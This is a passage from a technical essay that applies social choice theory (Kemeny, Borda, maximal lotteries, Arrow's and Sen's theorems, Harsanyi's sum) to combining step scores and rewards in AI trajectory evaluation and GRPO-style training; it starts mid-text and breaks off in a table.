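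*Kemeny's rule* picks the ranking that agrees with the evaluation points on the most pairs, summed over all the points. Seven points and three pairs make 21 comparisons. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 of them. B, C, A and C, A, B agree with 11 each, and the other three rankings with 10 or fewer. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) gives an equivalent description, in which the rule picks the ranking that contradicts majorities with the smallest total margin. A, B, C contradicts only C's win over A, which has a margin of 1. Every other ranking contradicts at least one majority with a margin of 3.

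*Ranked pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, sorts the majorities from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, then rejects C over A, so the result is again A, B, C. With three candidates, ranked pairs and Kemeny both break a cycle at its weakest majority. With more candidates they can differ, because Kemeny minimizes the total strength of the majorities it overrules, while ranked pairs may overrule several weak majorities to keep one strong one.

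A *maximal lottery* gives each candidate a probability, chosen so that no opponent can beat the lottery on average in a two-player game. Each player names a candidate, and the player whose candidate is preferred by the majority scores the majority margin, so naming A against B scores 3. If we name A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, our average score is c − 3b against an opponent who always names A, 3a − 3c against B, and 3b − a against C. All three must be zero, which gives 3/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 3/7 for C. In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C gets as much as A although Borda and Kemeny both rank C last.

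| Rule | Result | Always picks a candidate that beats every other? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | A, B, C | No | Adding up ranks |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | Yes | Counting majorities |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | Yes | Hard for many candidates |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | Yes | Sorting majorities |
| Maximal lottery | A 3/7, B 1/7, C 3/7 | Yes | One linear program |

A candidate that beats every other by a majority is a *Condorcet winner*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Borda fails to choose one. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. A majority rank blue first, so blue is the Condorcet winner. But red wins under Borda, by 7 marks to 6, because nobody ranks red last.

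### The winner depends on the other candidates

Removing B from the seven-point profile leaves two candidates, so every rule in the table reduces to a majority vote, and C beats A by 4 to 3. Borda, Kemeny and ranked pairs all put A first when B was included, so their winner changes even though the order of A and C stays the same at every evaluation point.

Every rule that picks a single winner and follows the majority when there are two candidates can change its winner when a losing candidate is removed. In any three-way cycle, a majority prefers one of the other candidates to the winner. If we remove the third candidate, the one the majority prefers wins instead.

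Maximal lotteries offer partial protection because removing a candidate with zero probability leaves the lottery unchanged, at least when an odd number of points give rankings without ties. In the colour example, green does not affect the lottery, but its presence switches the Borda winner from blue to red. The protection does not extend to the seven-point profile, where B has a probability of 1/7 and removing it moves all the probability to C.

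Near-duplicates also often cause trouble, because a language model often writes almost the same solution twice. Suppose the batch also contains B′, a slightly worse copy that every point ranks immediately below B. The Borda totals become 13 for A, 14 for B, 7 for B′ and 8 for C, so B wins because it gets points for outranking its copy. The Kemeny ranking still starts with A, and the lottery gives A, B and C the same probabilities as before and B′ a probability of zero. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list this resistance to copies as a general property of maximal lotteries.

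All these rules remain sensitive to noise when majorities are narrow. If one of the three points that ranked A, B, C swaps its last two candidates, B's lead over C falls to 4 to 3. Kemeny then has a tie between the rankings A, B, C and C, A, B. The lottery now gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so C becomes the most likely choice. Noise in a score based on eight completions could easily cause such a swap.

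In 1988, H. Peyton Young gave one reason to choose between the Kemeny and Borda rules. Young assumed that there is a true ranking and that each voter independently orders each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true ranking. If the probability is only slightly above one half, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be best. The argument suits evaluation points that disagree because of noise. It is weaker if their errors are correlated, and it does not apply if the points measure different qualities.

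### How hard is Kemeny's rule to compute?

Three candidates have six possible rankings and eight have 40,320, which a program can check almost instantly, but sixty-four have about 10⁸⁹. Better algorithms avoid listing every ranking, but the problem is *NP-hard*, which means computer scientists do not expect any algorithm to solve all large cases quickly.

Finding the best ranking is hard even when a trajectory has only a few evaluation points. With two points it is trivial, because either point's ranking is already optimal. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is hard for four rankings, and asked whether it is also hard for three. Peters answered the question in July 2026 with a proof that it is. Adding two exactly opposite rankings leaves the best ranking unchanged, so both results extend to larger numbers, and the problem is hard for every fixed number of rankings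 from three upwards. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the proof for three rankings in about four hours, starting from its own earlier proof for five. Peters then simplified the proof with the help of AI models and checked it in the proof language Lean.

Best-of-N requires only a winner, not a full ranking, but finding a Kemeny winner is still computationally hard. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* reports that deciding whether a candidate comes first in some Kemeny ranking is complete for the complexity class Θ₂ᵖ, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP.

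These results describe the worst case as the number of candidates grows. With 16 candidates, an algorithm that works through subsets instead of rankings has only 65,536 subsets to check. If every candidate in a small group beats every candidate outside it, Kemeny's rule ranks that group first, so the difficult search can be limited to the group. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites a 2010 result that sorting candidates by their total losses produces a ranking whose total disagreement with the votes is at most five times the minimum. This sorting gives the same order as the Borda count, so a developer can use Borda as a fast approximation to Kemeny, though Borda lacks Kemeny's guarantee of picking a Condorcet winner when one exists.

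### Rankings that cannot cycle

Pairwise majority satisfies independence, so it is the obvious rule to use if the rankings have enough structure to prevent cycles. The best-known such structure is *single-peakedness*. A profile is single-peaked if we can arrange the candidates along a line so that every voter has a favourite position and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. Voters choosing a tax rate or thermostat setting often have preferences like this.

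*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives a short proof that an odd number of single-peaked rankings cannot produce a majority cycle. Take any three candidates, with y between x and z on the line. No voter can rank y last of the three, because the ranking would then have two peaks. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter ranks x above y and z above x. That voter ranks y last, which is impossible. The same argument rules out the cycle in the other direction. In the seven-point profile, each of the three candidates is ranked last at some point, so no ordering of them along a line makes every ranking single-peaked.

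*Group-separable* rankings also prevent cycles. As *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) explains, every set of two or more candidates must split into two groups so that each voter ranks one whole group above the other, though voters may disagree about which group is better. Any three candidates therefore split into one candidate, x, and the other two, y and z. Every voter ranks x either first or last of the three, so the voters who prefer x to y are the same ones who prefer x to z. With an odd number of voters, x either beats both or loses to both, so the three cannot form a cycle.

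Evaluation points could have single-peaked preferences over image candidates if the candidates differ mainly in how busy they are. An early scorer might favour sparse pictures, a late scorer crowded ones, and the points between them something in the middle. If the candidates also differ independently in sharpness or accuracy, the preferences will probably not be single-peaked along any one line.

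Group-separability is more plausible for solutions from a branching search. Suppose four candidates use induction and four use algebra, and each group splits again at a later step. If the shared approach affects the evaluation at every point more than the later steps do, each evaluation ranks all of one group above all of the other. If the same is true at each later split, the profile is group-separable. An obvious error in one algebraic solution could break this pattern by putting it below all the inductive solutions while the other algebraic ones stay above them.

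Evaluation points are also ordered in time, which suggests a third condition. Rankings are *single-crossing* if we can order the voters so that any two candidates change places at most once along the order. If the order is time, a candidate that overtakes a rival stays ahead. The points that prefer one candidate to the other then all lie at one end of the trajectory, so if they are a majority they include the middle point. With an odd number of points, majority voting therefore reproduces the middle point's ranking. This prevents cycles, but following the middle point is strange if later points have better information. The three-point example is not single-crossing, because A leads B early, falls behind and then leads again.

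*Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* observes that real elections are almost never exactly single-peaked, group-separable or single-crossing. But Elkind and colleagues cite several studies that found few cycles in real elections. Both findings can be true because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary to prevent cycles.

### How often do cycles occur?

A literature search found no measurement of how often the evaluation points of trajectories produce majority cycles. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks, where different metrics rank the same language models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from HELM MMLU, which tests language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It treats each metric, such as accuracy, response time or output length, as a voter and the language models as the candidates.

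They found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of three metrics. This criterion is easy to meet, because a subject counts if any three of the six metrics produce a cycle among any three models. That allows 20 combinations of metrics and as many as 1,771 combinations of models per subject.

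The same researchers tested Borda's stability by taking the 15 most accurate models in each subject and adding one more. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one such addition reversed the order of two or more of the original models. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. A subject is easily included in the 44, since 15 models form 105 pairs and reversing one pair is enough.

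A second set of experiments better reflects typical behaviour. Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics and tested each of the 3,486 settings on all 57 subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the resulting profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. The rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 1,426 settings (41%) and group-separable on every subject in 1,208. Breaking tied scores at random instead of alphabetically reduced the single-peaked share to about 30%, so part of the structure came from the tie-breaking.

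Much of the agreement also came from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. Four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy, differing only in how strictly they matched the answer. With three accuracy metrics, majority voting was always consistent, but with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it was consistent 81% of the time. With three metrics, the share of consistent rankings also fell as the number of models grew, from 98% for three models to 80% for nine, though random rankings of nine models were consistent only 14% of the time.

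If trajectories behave similarly, successive scores from a single PRM should seldom cycle, because they estimate much the same quantity. Cycles should be more common if early scores measure layout and late ones measure texture. This is an extrapolation, but developers could easily test it with stored scores, especially for diffusion models, whose steps already match. As a baseline, random rankings of three candidates at three points produce a cycle 5.6% of the time. Even if only one triple in a thousand cycled, a batch of 64 candidates would contain about 40 cyclic triples.

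Most of those cycles would not matter for best-of-N, which needs only a Condorcet winner. In the OpenML benchmark, which compares classifiers by accuracy and two measures of speed, Gordienko and colleagues found a consistent ranking on only 40 of 80 datasets but a Condorcet winner on 61. Where there is none, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group of candidates in which every member beats every candidate outside it. The developer can then choose among them by whichever criterion matters most.

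### Why a cycle rules out a reward model

Researchers have studied cycles more closely in preference data for language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a developer fits a reward model to their choices, then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Here the voters are people and the candidates are responses, but the mathematics is the same if evaluation points supply the comparisons.

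A reward is a single number, so rewards give a consistent order. If a majority prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can follow every majority, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) also prove the converse in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*: if there are no ties and no cycles, a reward that follows every majority exists. They show that checking for cycles among three responses is enough. In a longer cycle, compare the first response with the third. If the third wins, the first three form a cycle. If the first wins, we can drop the second and get a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle of three.

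The usual way to fit rewards is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives the probability that people prefer A to B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward. The log-odds of each preference therefore equal the difference in rewards, and these differences add up to zero around any cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider a cycle of three responses in which each is preferred to the next with probability 2/3. Each preference has log-odds of log 2, so the total is 3 log 2 rather than zero, and no rewards can produce these preferences.

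Fitting the model to data that contain a cycle still produces rewards, but they can be misleading. Fitted to the seven-point profile, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the model predicts that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% and A beats C 59%. The actual shares are 71%, 71% and 43%, so the model's largest predicted margin is for the one pair it gets the wrong way round. It ranks the options A, B, C, as Borda does, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that this agreement holds in general when rewards are unrestricted.

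Liu and colleagues show that if at least three people rank n responses independently and at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. It is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. The result still holds if some responses are more popular than others, provided the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits. For three responses, Liu and colleagues also drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings and found that about 6% produced a cycle.

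Condorcet winners become rare more slowly as the number of candidates, n, grows. With an odd number m of random voters, the probability that one exists falls roughly as n to the power 1 − 2m/(m + 1). For three voters the power is −1/2, so four times as many candidates means half the chance of a Condorcet winner. The problem is probably smaller for evaluation points, whose rankings are neither random nor independent. Even so, generating more candidates can make the disagreement harder to resolve, especially if the candidates are close in quality.

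Dong and colleagues found that giving a reward model more detailed features can also expose more cycles. A reward model first converts each response into a list of features. Crude features make different responses look identical, which hides some preferences. Richer features separate those responses and reveal comparisons that no single reward can fit. On three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A larger reward model for step scores will therefore not necessarily remove disagreement that comes from the preferences themselves.

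### Which conditions can linear rewards satisfy?

Reward models can fail to respect a majority or even a unanimous preference when there is no cycle. Many compute a reward as a weighted sum of features, which limits the rankings they can produce. In the simplest case, given by Nasipuri and colleagues, three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them only in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, so four of the six possible rankings are unavailable.

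*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests rules for fitting a linear reward against two requirements. *Pareto optimality*, like Arrow's weak Pareto condition, requires the reward to respect every unanimous preference. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the rule to produce the majority ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and a linear reward can produce it. The paper proves that fitting with any of the usual convex loss functions, including Bradley–Terry's, can violate both.

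The proof uses three responses, a, b and c, and a near copy of each. Everyone prefers the copy of c to c itself. But people disagree about a, b and c, and fitting the majority's preferences among them puts a positive weight on the first feature. The copy of c has slightly less of that feature than c, so it gets a lower reward. Changing the weight could correct this, but it would worsen the fit on a, b and c, and it would hardly reduce the loss on c and its copy because they are almost identical.

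Ge and colleagues prove that every rule using only the majority result for each pair violates Pareto optimality when rewards must be linear. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the remaining candidate with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could place there without overruling a unanimous preference. The resulting ranking is Pareto optimal and fits a linear reward, assuming each person's own ranking comes from a linear reward.

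Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They allow each response's reward to be adjusted and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the requirements. If the majorities form a cycle, they discard enough majority preferences to break it but keep every unanimous one. The adjustments exist only for responses in the training data, so a second version also penalizes errors in the linear part, which can score new responses. On a dataset of real preferences, its linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

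For trajectories, overruling a unanimous preference is the more serious failure. The risk is greatest for nearly identical attempts, which are common in a batch from one model.

### Training and evaluating with lotteries

A developer can train directly on pairwise preferences instead of fitting rewards. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, treats training as a game between two language models, each of which tries to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution of this game is a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random. According to Liu and colleagues, if there are no ties, the trained model always gives the Condorcet winner when one exists and otherwise divides its probability among at least three responses.

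Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model, to name a favourite colour. They trained it on 2,048 artificial comparisons from each of several imaginary populations. When three out of five people ranked blue first and two ranked red first, the model answered red almost every time under ordinary RLHF and blue under the lottery method. When the preferences formed a symmetric cycle, the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF arbitrarily settled on green. The algorithms behaved as the theory predicts, but the experiment involved only three one-word answers.

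For questions of opinion, a mixture of answers is useful because it represents minority views. Evaluation points have no views to represent, so there is less reason to use a lottery in reasoning or tool use. On the seven-point profile, the lottery would return C with probability 3/7, even though Borda and Kemeny rank C last. A lottery may still be useful in training, where keeping several approaches can be better than committing to one because of a narrow majority.

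Lotteries can also compare agents. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) proposes NashEval, which learns a separate lottery for each context, such as a prompt or a type of user. Every agent with a positive probability counts as a winner for that context. NashEval also adds a penalty term to the game, which makes the solution unique and limits how far a small error in the margins can move it. This would soften jumps like the one a single swap caused in the seven-point profile. The penalty can include the cost of running each agent, so an expensive agent needs a larger advantage.

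NashEval is designed for incomplete data, in which each voter compares only a few agents. It estimates the missing comparisons and corrects for how likely each comparison was to be made. Trajectories have similar gaps, since one agent may visit a page of search results that another never reaches. But the correction assumes that, within a context, whether a comparison is missing does not depend on its result. That is doubtful for trajectories, because an agent may have missed the page because it was doing badly.

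## When can scores given at different points be combined as numbers?

Rules that use only rankings avoid cycles by letting C affect the order of A and B. Adding up the scores does not have this problem, because C's scores don't change A's total or B's total. If scores from different evaluation points are comparable, the sum meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for scores instead of rankings. The degree of comparability a developer needs depends on the rule.

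### Why numbers alone are not enough

In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework by letting each voter give every candidate a number. Suppose the numbers at each evaluation point are like temperatures, where differences are meaningful but the zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary. Suppose also that we don't know how to convert one point's scale into another's. Multiplying the early scores by ten or adding three to them then doesn't change what they mean, so an aggregation rule should return the same ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen proved that with three or more candidates, no rule with this property meets Arrow's conditions.

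Suppose A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.70 at one point. By stretching and shifting that point's scale, we can turn these scores into 0.51 and 0.50, or into any other two numbers with A's higher. If such changes make no difference to the result, and if the order of A and B depends only on their own scores (independence), then the only usable fact is that A scores higher at that point. The rule can therefore use only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies. A third candidate's score could show whether A's lead is large compared with other differences at that point, but independence rules out using it.

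The impossibility disappears once we know something about how the scales relate. The table shows what each rule presupposes.

| Rule | What the evaluation points must share | Changes that never alter the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A unit | Multiplying all scores by one positive number, or adding a different constant at each point |
| Minimum or median | A scale of levels | Applying one increasing function to all scores |
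| Product | Nothing, but each point needs a ratio scale with a true zero | Multiplying each point's scores by its own positive number |
| Number of scores below a pass mark | The meaning of a pass | Any increasing function at each point that leaves the pass mark in place |
| Last score | Nothing | Any increasing function at each point |

We can check the entry for the product by halving the early scores in the running example, to 0.475 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.20 for C. The products halve too, to 0.190, 0.189 and 0.126, so A still wins, and C still wins on the last score. But the winner changes from A to B under the mean, from B to A under the minimum, and from A to C under the median. If we instead add 0.05 to the original early scores, all the means rise equally and A keeps its lead on the mean, but B now wins on the product, by 0.405 to 0.400.

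The economists Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if both levels and differences are comparable, a rule must either rank candidates by their total scores, except perhaps when totals tie, or compare the lowest scores first, then the second lowest, and so on. Besides Arrow's conditions, their theorem requires the rule to treat all points alike, reward any improvement, ignore points that rate all candidates equally, and meet a mild condition of fairness towards low scores. The theorem excludes ranking by the product, which also needs a true zero.

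These results assume that every candidate has the same number of scores. When trajectories differ in length, ten steps at 0.2 have a higher sum than two steps at 0.9. The same problem arises in population ethics, where a huge population with lives barely worth living can have a higher total welfare than a small, happy one. One proposed solution is to subtract a "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding. With a critical level of 0.5 per step, the long trajectory scores −3.0 and the short one 0.8. But this requires a level that means the same at every step. Averaging has a similar requirement, because adding a constant to the scores at step 9 alone would raise the averages of only the candidates that reach step 9.

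Scores that predict eventual success are the easiest to compare. If they are accurate as probabilities, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success at both step 3 and step 9, so scores at the two steps have the same zero and unit, and their levels can be compared. Developers can test this by recording how often trajectories with a given score succeed, separately for each step, and can correct the scores if the rates differ. No equivalent test exists for an early score that measures layout and a late one that measures texture, so somebody has to decide how many points of one equal a point of the other.

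### Grades and the median

Judges of wine, gymnastics and piano competitions usually give grades instead of rankings. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, propose doing the same in elections, using an ordered set of grades that all voters understand alike. They list five requirements for a method that turns the judges' grades into one final grade per candidate:

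- It treats all candidates alike.
- It treats all judges alike.
- If the judges all give a candidate the same grade, that is the final grade.
- Raising a candidate's grades never lowers its final grade, and raising all of them raises it.
- A candidate's final grade depends only on its own grades.

They prove that a method meets these requirements if and only if it applies the same suitable function, such as the mean or the median, to each candidate's grades.

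The median depends only on the order of the grades, so nobody has to decide whether the step from "poor" to "fair" is as large as the step from "good" to "excellent". With an odd number of graders, it meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. It also resists exaggeration by individual graders. To get around the impossibility results on theory choice, Boyer Kassem applies *majority judgment*, a refinement of median grading, to scientific theories graded on each criterion.

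In the running example, the median puts A first with 0.80 and leaves B and C tied on 0.70. The median can also contradict a majority. If X scores 1, 3 and 4 out of five at three points, and Y scores 2, 2 and 5, Y does better at two of the three points but X has the higher median. A more serious problem for reasoning is that scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a median of 0.9, even if the 0.1 marks a fatal error. The median therefore works better for combining several opinions about the same thing than for combining single opinions about different steps.

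All of this depends on a shared understanding of the grades. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* gives an example of what can go wrong without it. Two job applicants, Jack and Jill, each take two tests. Mr. Easy gives a B for any mark from 60%, while Ms. Measly requires 85% for a B and gives a D for marks as high as 65%. Jack gets 63% from Easy and 88% from Measly, and earns two Bs. Jill gets 89% from Easy and 64% from Measly, and earns a B and a D. Jack has the better grades, but Jill has the higher average mark, which someone who sees only the grades cannot know.

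Morreau calls a grading rule *sound* if, whenever it ranks one item above another, that ranking reflects the graders' underlying opinions. A rule can be sound and also meet Arrow's conditions if all graders are known to use the same thresholds, but under certain assumptions no rule can do both if their thresholds could be anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grades in that case contain no more information than rankings, so a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies again.

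Different thresholds can sometimes help by separating more items, and Morreau's later work *Supergrading* develops a method that benefits from this. If two graders agree on the order of the candidates, but one passes everything above 0.5 and the other everything above 0.8, together they distinguish three levels of quality. With identical pass marks they would distinguish only two. This is useful for ranking the candidates, but it doesn't make a median meaningful when the grades mean different things.

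### Median scores for agent trajectories

Developers already use medians to combine several language models' scores of an agent's work. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of paired agent trajectories for testing reward models. Three judge models, none of which had generated the trajectories, scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median. Combining these scores raises the same comparability problem as combining scores from different points along a trajectory, although each judge here scored the whole trajectory.

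Written scoring criteria help judges use scores in a similar way. In planning tasks, for instance, a trajectory gets a 1 if the agent claims to have used a tool without calling it, or claims that a tool returned facts that are not in its output. This defines the lowest grade more precisely than a word like "poor" would.

Because a median can hide disagreement, Wang and colleagues also ordered a further review if the three scores spanned two or more grades, if the judges disagreed about a critical fault such as a safety violation, or if candidates tied. They discarded cases that remained ambiguous. After pairing better and worse trajectories, they had a separate judge compare each pair directly and kept only the pairs where it agreed. Two people then independently chose the better trajectory in 291 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged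 from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for safety refusals. These figures show that people can judge the pairs consistently, but not how much the median contributed, since the other checks removed many of the difficult cases.

Similar models on a panel may make the same errors, while more varied models may interpret the scale differently from one another. *The wisdom of collective grading* describes the same tension in groups of people, where those who know different things often also understand grades differently. Having every judge score the same few reference trajectories would show whether one judge is more lenient than the others.

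### What normalisation does

When scores have no common unit, developers often create one by *standardising* the scores at each evaluation point with the group's mean and standard deviation, as GRPO does with the scores of whole candidates. The unit then depends on which candidates are in the group. This is how a third candidate reversed the order of A and B in the earlier example about independence.

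A and B had the same raw sum in that example. In the next one, A's raw sum is 0.20 and B's is 0.18, and again only C's scores change. The totals below use the sample standard deviation.

| Candidate | Original scores | Standardised total | Scores after changing C | Standardised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0 | −1.38 | 0.20, 0 | 0.26 |
| B | 0, 0.18 | 0.24 | 0, 0.18 | −1.40 |
| C | 1, 0.09 | 1.13 | 0.10, 1 | 1.14 |

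B ranks above A before the change and below it afterward. Before the change, A leads B by only 0.38 standard deviations at the first point, and B leads A by 2 at the second. After the change, A's lead is 2 and B's is only 0.34. C ranks first both times, so best-of-N would return it either way, but a method that trains on all three candidates would treat A and B differently after the change.

If scores at the two points share a unit, A is better and standardising gives the wrong answer in the first case. If they do not, the raw sums are meaningless too. Standardising replaces the missing exchange rate between the points with the ratio of their score spreads in one batch.

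Replacing scores with ranks has the same effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only the order of the rewards in a group, on the grounds that reward models are trained on comparisons and the sizes of their scores are not reliably meaningful. In the example, the Borda count also ranks B above A before the change and A above B after it.

A developer can prevent these reversals by measuring each point's mean and standard deviation once, on a fixed reference set, and using those figures for every group. C's scores then cannot affect the order of A and B. The choice of reference set still determines how much each point counts, but it does so in the same way for every prompt.

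### Several rewards in GRPO

When GRPO combines several rewards, the result can depend on whether they are added or standardised first. The usual method adds the rewards, then standardises the total. In the example above, this gives A an advantage of −0.56 and B an advantage of −0.60, both before and after C changes. The group affects the size of the advantages but not their ranking, which always follows the raw sum.

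*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. It standardises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the totals across the whole training batch. In the example, it would reinforce B and discourage A in the first case, and do the opposite in the second. The final rescaling does not prevent this, because it treats all candidates alike.

GDPO standardises each reward before adding them, on the grounds that adding first discards information. Suppose there are two candidates and two rewards, each 0 or 1, and one candidate earns nothing. GRPO gives the candidates advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns a total of 1 or 2. GDPO gives the same advantages when the total is 1, but doubles them to −1.41 and 1.41 when it is 2. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves in general that adding first makes candidates with the same total indistinguishable,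 whereas standardising first usually does not. Losing that distinction is a defect only if the total fails to express what the developer wants.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two candidates, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. A lead of 0.01 and a lead of 0.90 both become advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. GDPO with two candidates and equal weights is therefore a majority vote among the rewards. Sen's theorem rests on the same argument, that the size of a lead can't be determined without a third candidate.

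In larger groups, the spread of each reward implicitly changes its weight. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, prove under simplifying assumptions that GDPO effectively divides each reward's weight by its standard deviation within the group for each prompt. In the example, the second point counts for about six times as much as the first before C changes, and for less than a fifth as much afterwards. The effect is small for rewards that are either 0 or 1. With four candidates, the standard deviation of such a reward is 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four score the same. The effect matters more for continuous scores, which most PRMs produce.

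Small spreads in scores may also be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's updates that, all else being equal, is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. An evaluation point that barely distinguishes the candidates can therefore have the most influence even though its information is the least reliable.

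GDPO nevertheless performed well in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to call tools, using one reward for correctness and one for format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. On the AIME mathematics competition, a model of similar size scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The advantage was less consistent in other tests, and with a larger model GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five mathematics benchmarks. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, the tool-calling model produced no correctly formatted answers. Removing that step does not change the order of candidates within a group, so the size of the updates must have caused the failure.

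The same researchers found that explicit weights did not reliably control what the model prioritised. They rewarded a model for correct answers and for staying within a length limit. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on how often the model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With that condition, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This condition removes the need to decide how much brevity should offset an error, because a short wrong answer gets no length reward.

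Adding correlated rewards also distorts the total, because it counts whatever they share more than once. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, correlations between four rewards accounted for 57% of the variance of their standardised sum, with both rewards and spreads measured across the batch. Step scores from a single PRM are likely to overlap even more, since each score is based on text that includes the earlier steps. The researchers tried to remove the overlap by *whitening* the rewards, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated, before adding them. With three or four rewards, this raised the training reward by almost 4% compared with GDPO, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower.

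Whitening can also turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the second gets a negative weight if the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with those weights, the correctness and format rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

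### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

So far the sum has been one rule among several. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that it is the only acceptable one, provided that preferences extend to gambles. He assumed that each individual, and the group as a whole, maximises expected value. He also assumed *Pareto indifference*, which means that if every individual is indifferent between two options, so is the group. As Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem, the group's value must then be a constant plus a weighted sum of the individual values:

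V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

An example shows why other rules fail. Suppose image X scores 1 for layout and 0 for texture, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z scores 0.5 on both. A coin toss between X and Y has an expected score of 0.5 on each, the same as Z, so Pareto indifference requires Z to be as good as the coin toss. The sum meets this requirement because it gives both a value of 1. But the minimum gives Z a value of 0.5 and the coin toss a value of 0, because X and Y both have a minimum of 0. The product also fails, since it gives Z a value of 0.25 and the coin toss a value of 0.

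Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so it does not solve the problem of comparability. It does require the weights to be the same in every situation. GDPO's hidden weights change from one prompt to the next, so GDPO does not meet the theorem's conditions.

Pitis points out that Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that all individuals use the same probabilities. That is reasonable for layout and texture scores of a finished image, but doubtful for forward-looking scores given at steps 3 and 9, because the later scorer has seen six more steps and will assign different probabilities to the same outcomes. Harsanyi's argument therefore supports adding scores for different qualities more than adding successive estimates of the same quality.

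### What if the objectives discount the future differently?

Pitis shows that Harsanyi's sum causes problems when the objectives have different discount factors. In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its value lies mostly in the present. Work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. A plan's value is the sum of its discounted rewards from work and play.

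| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
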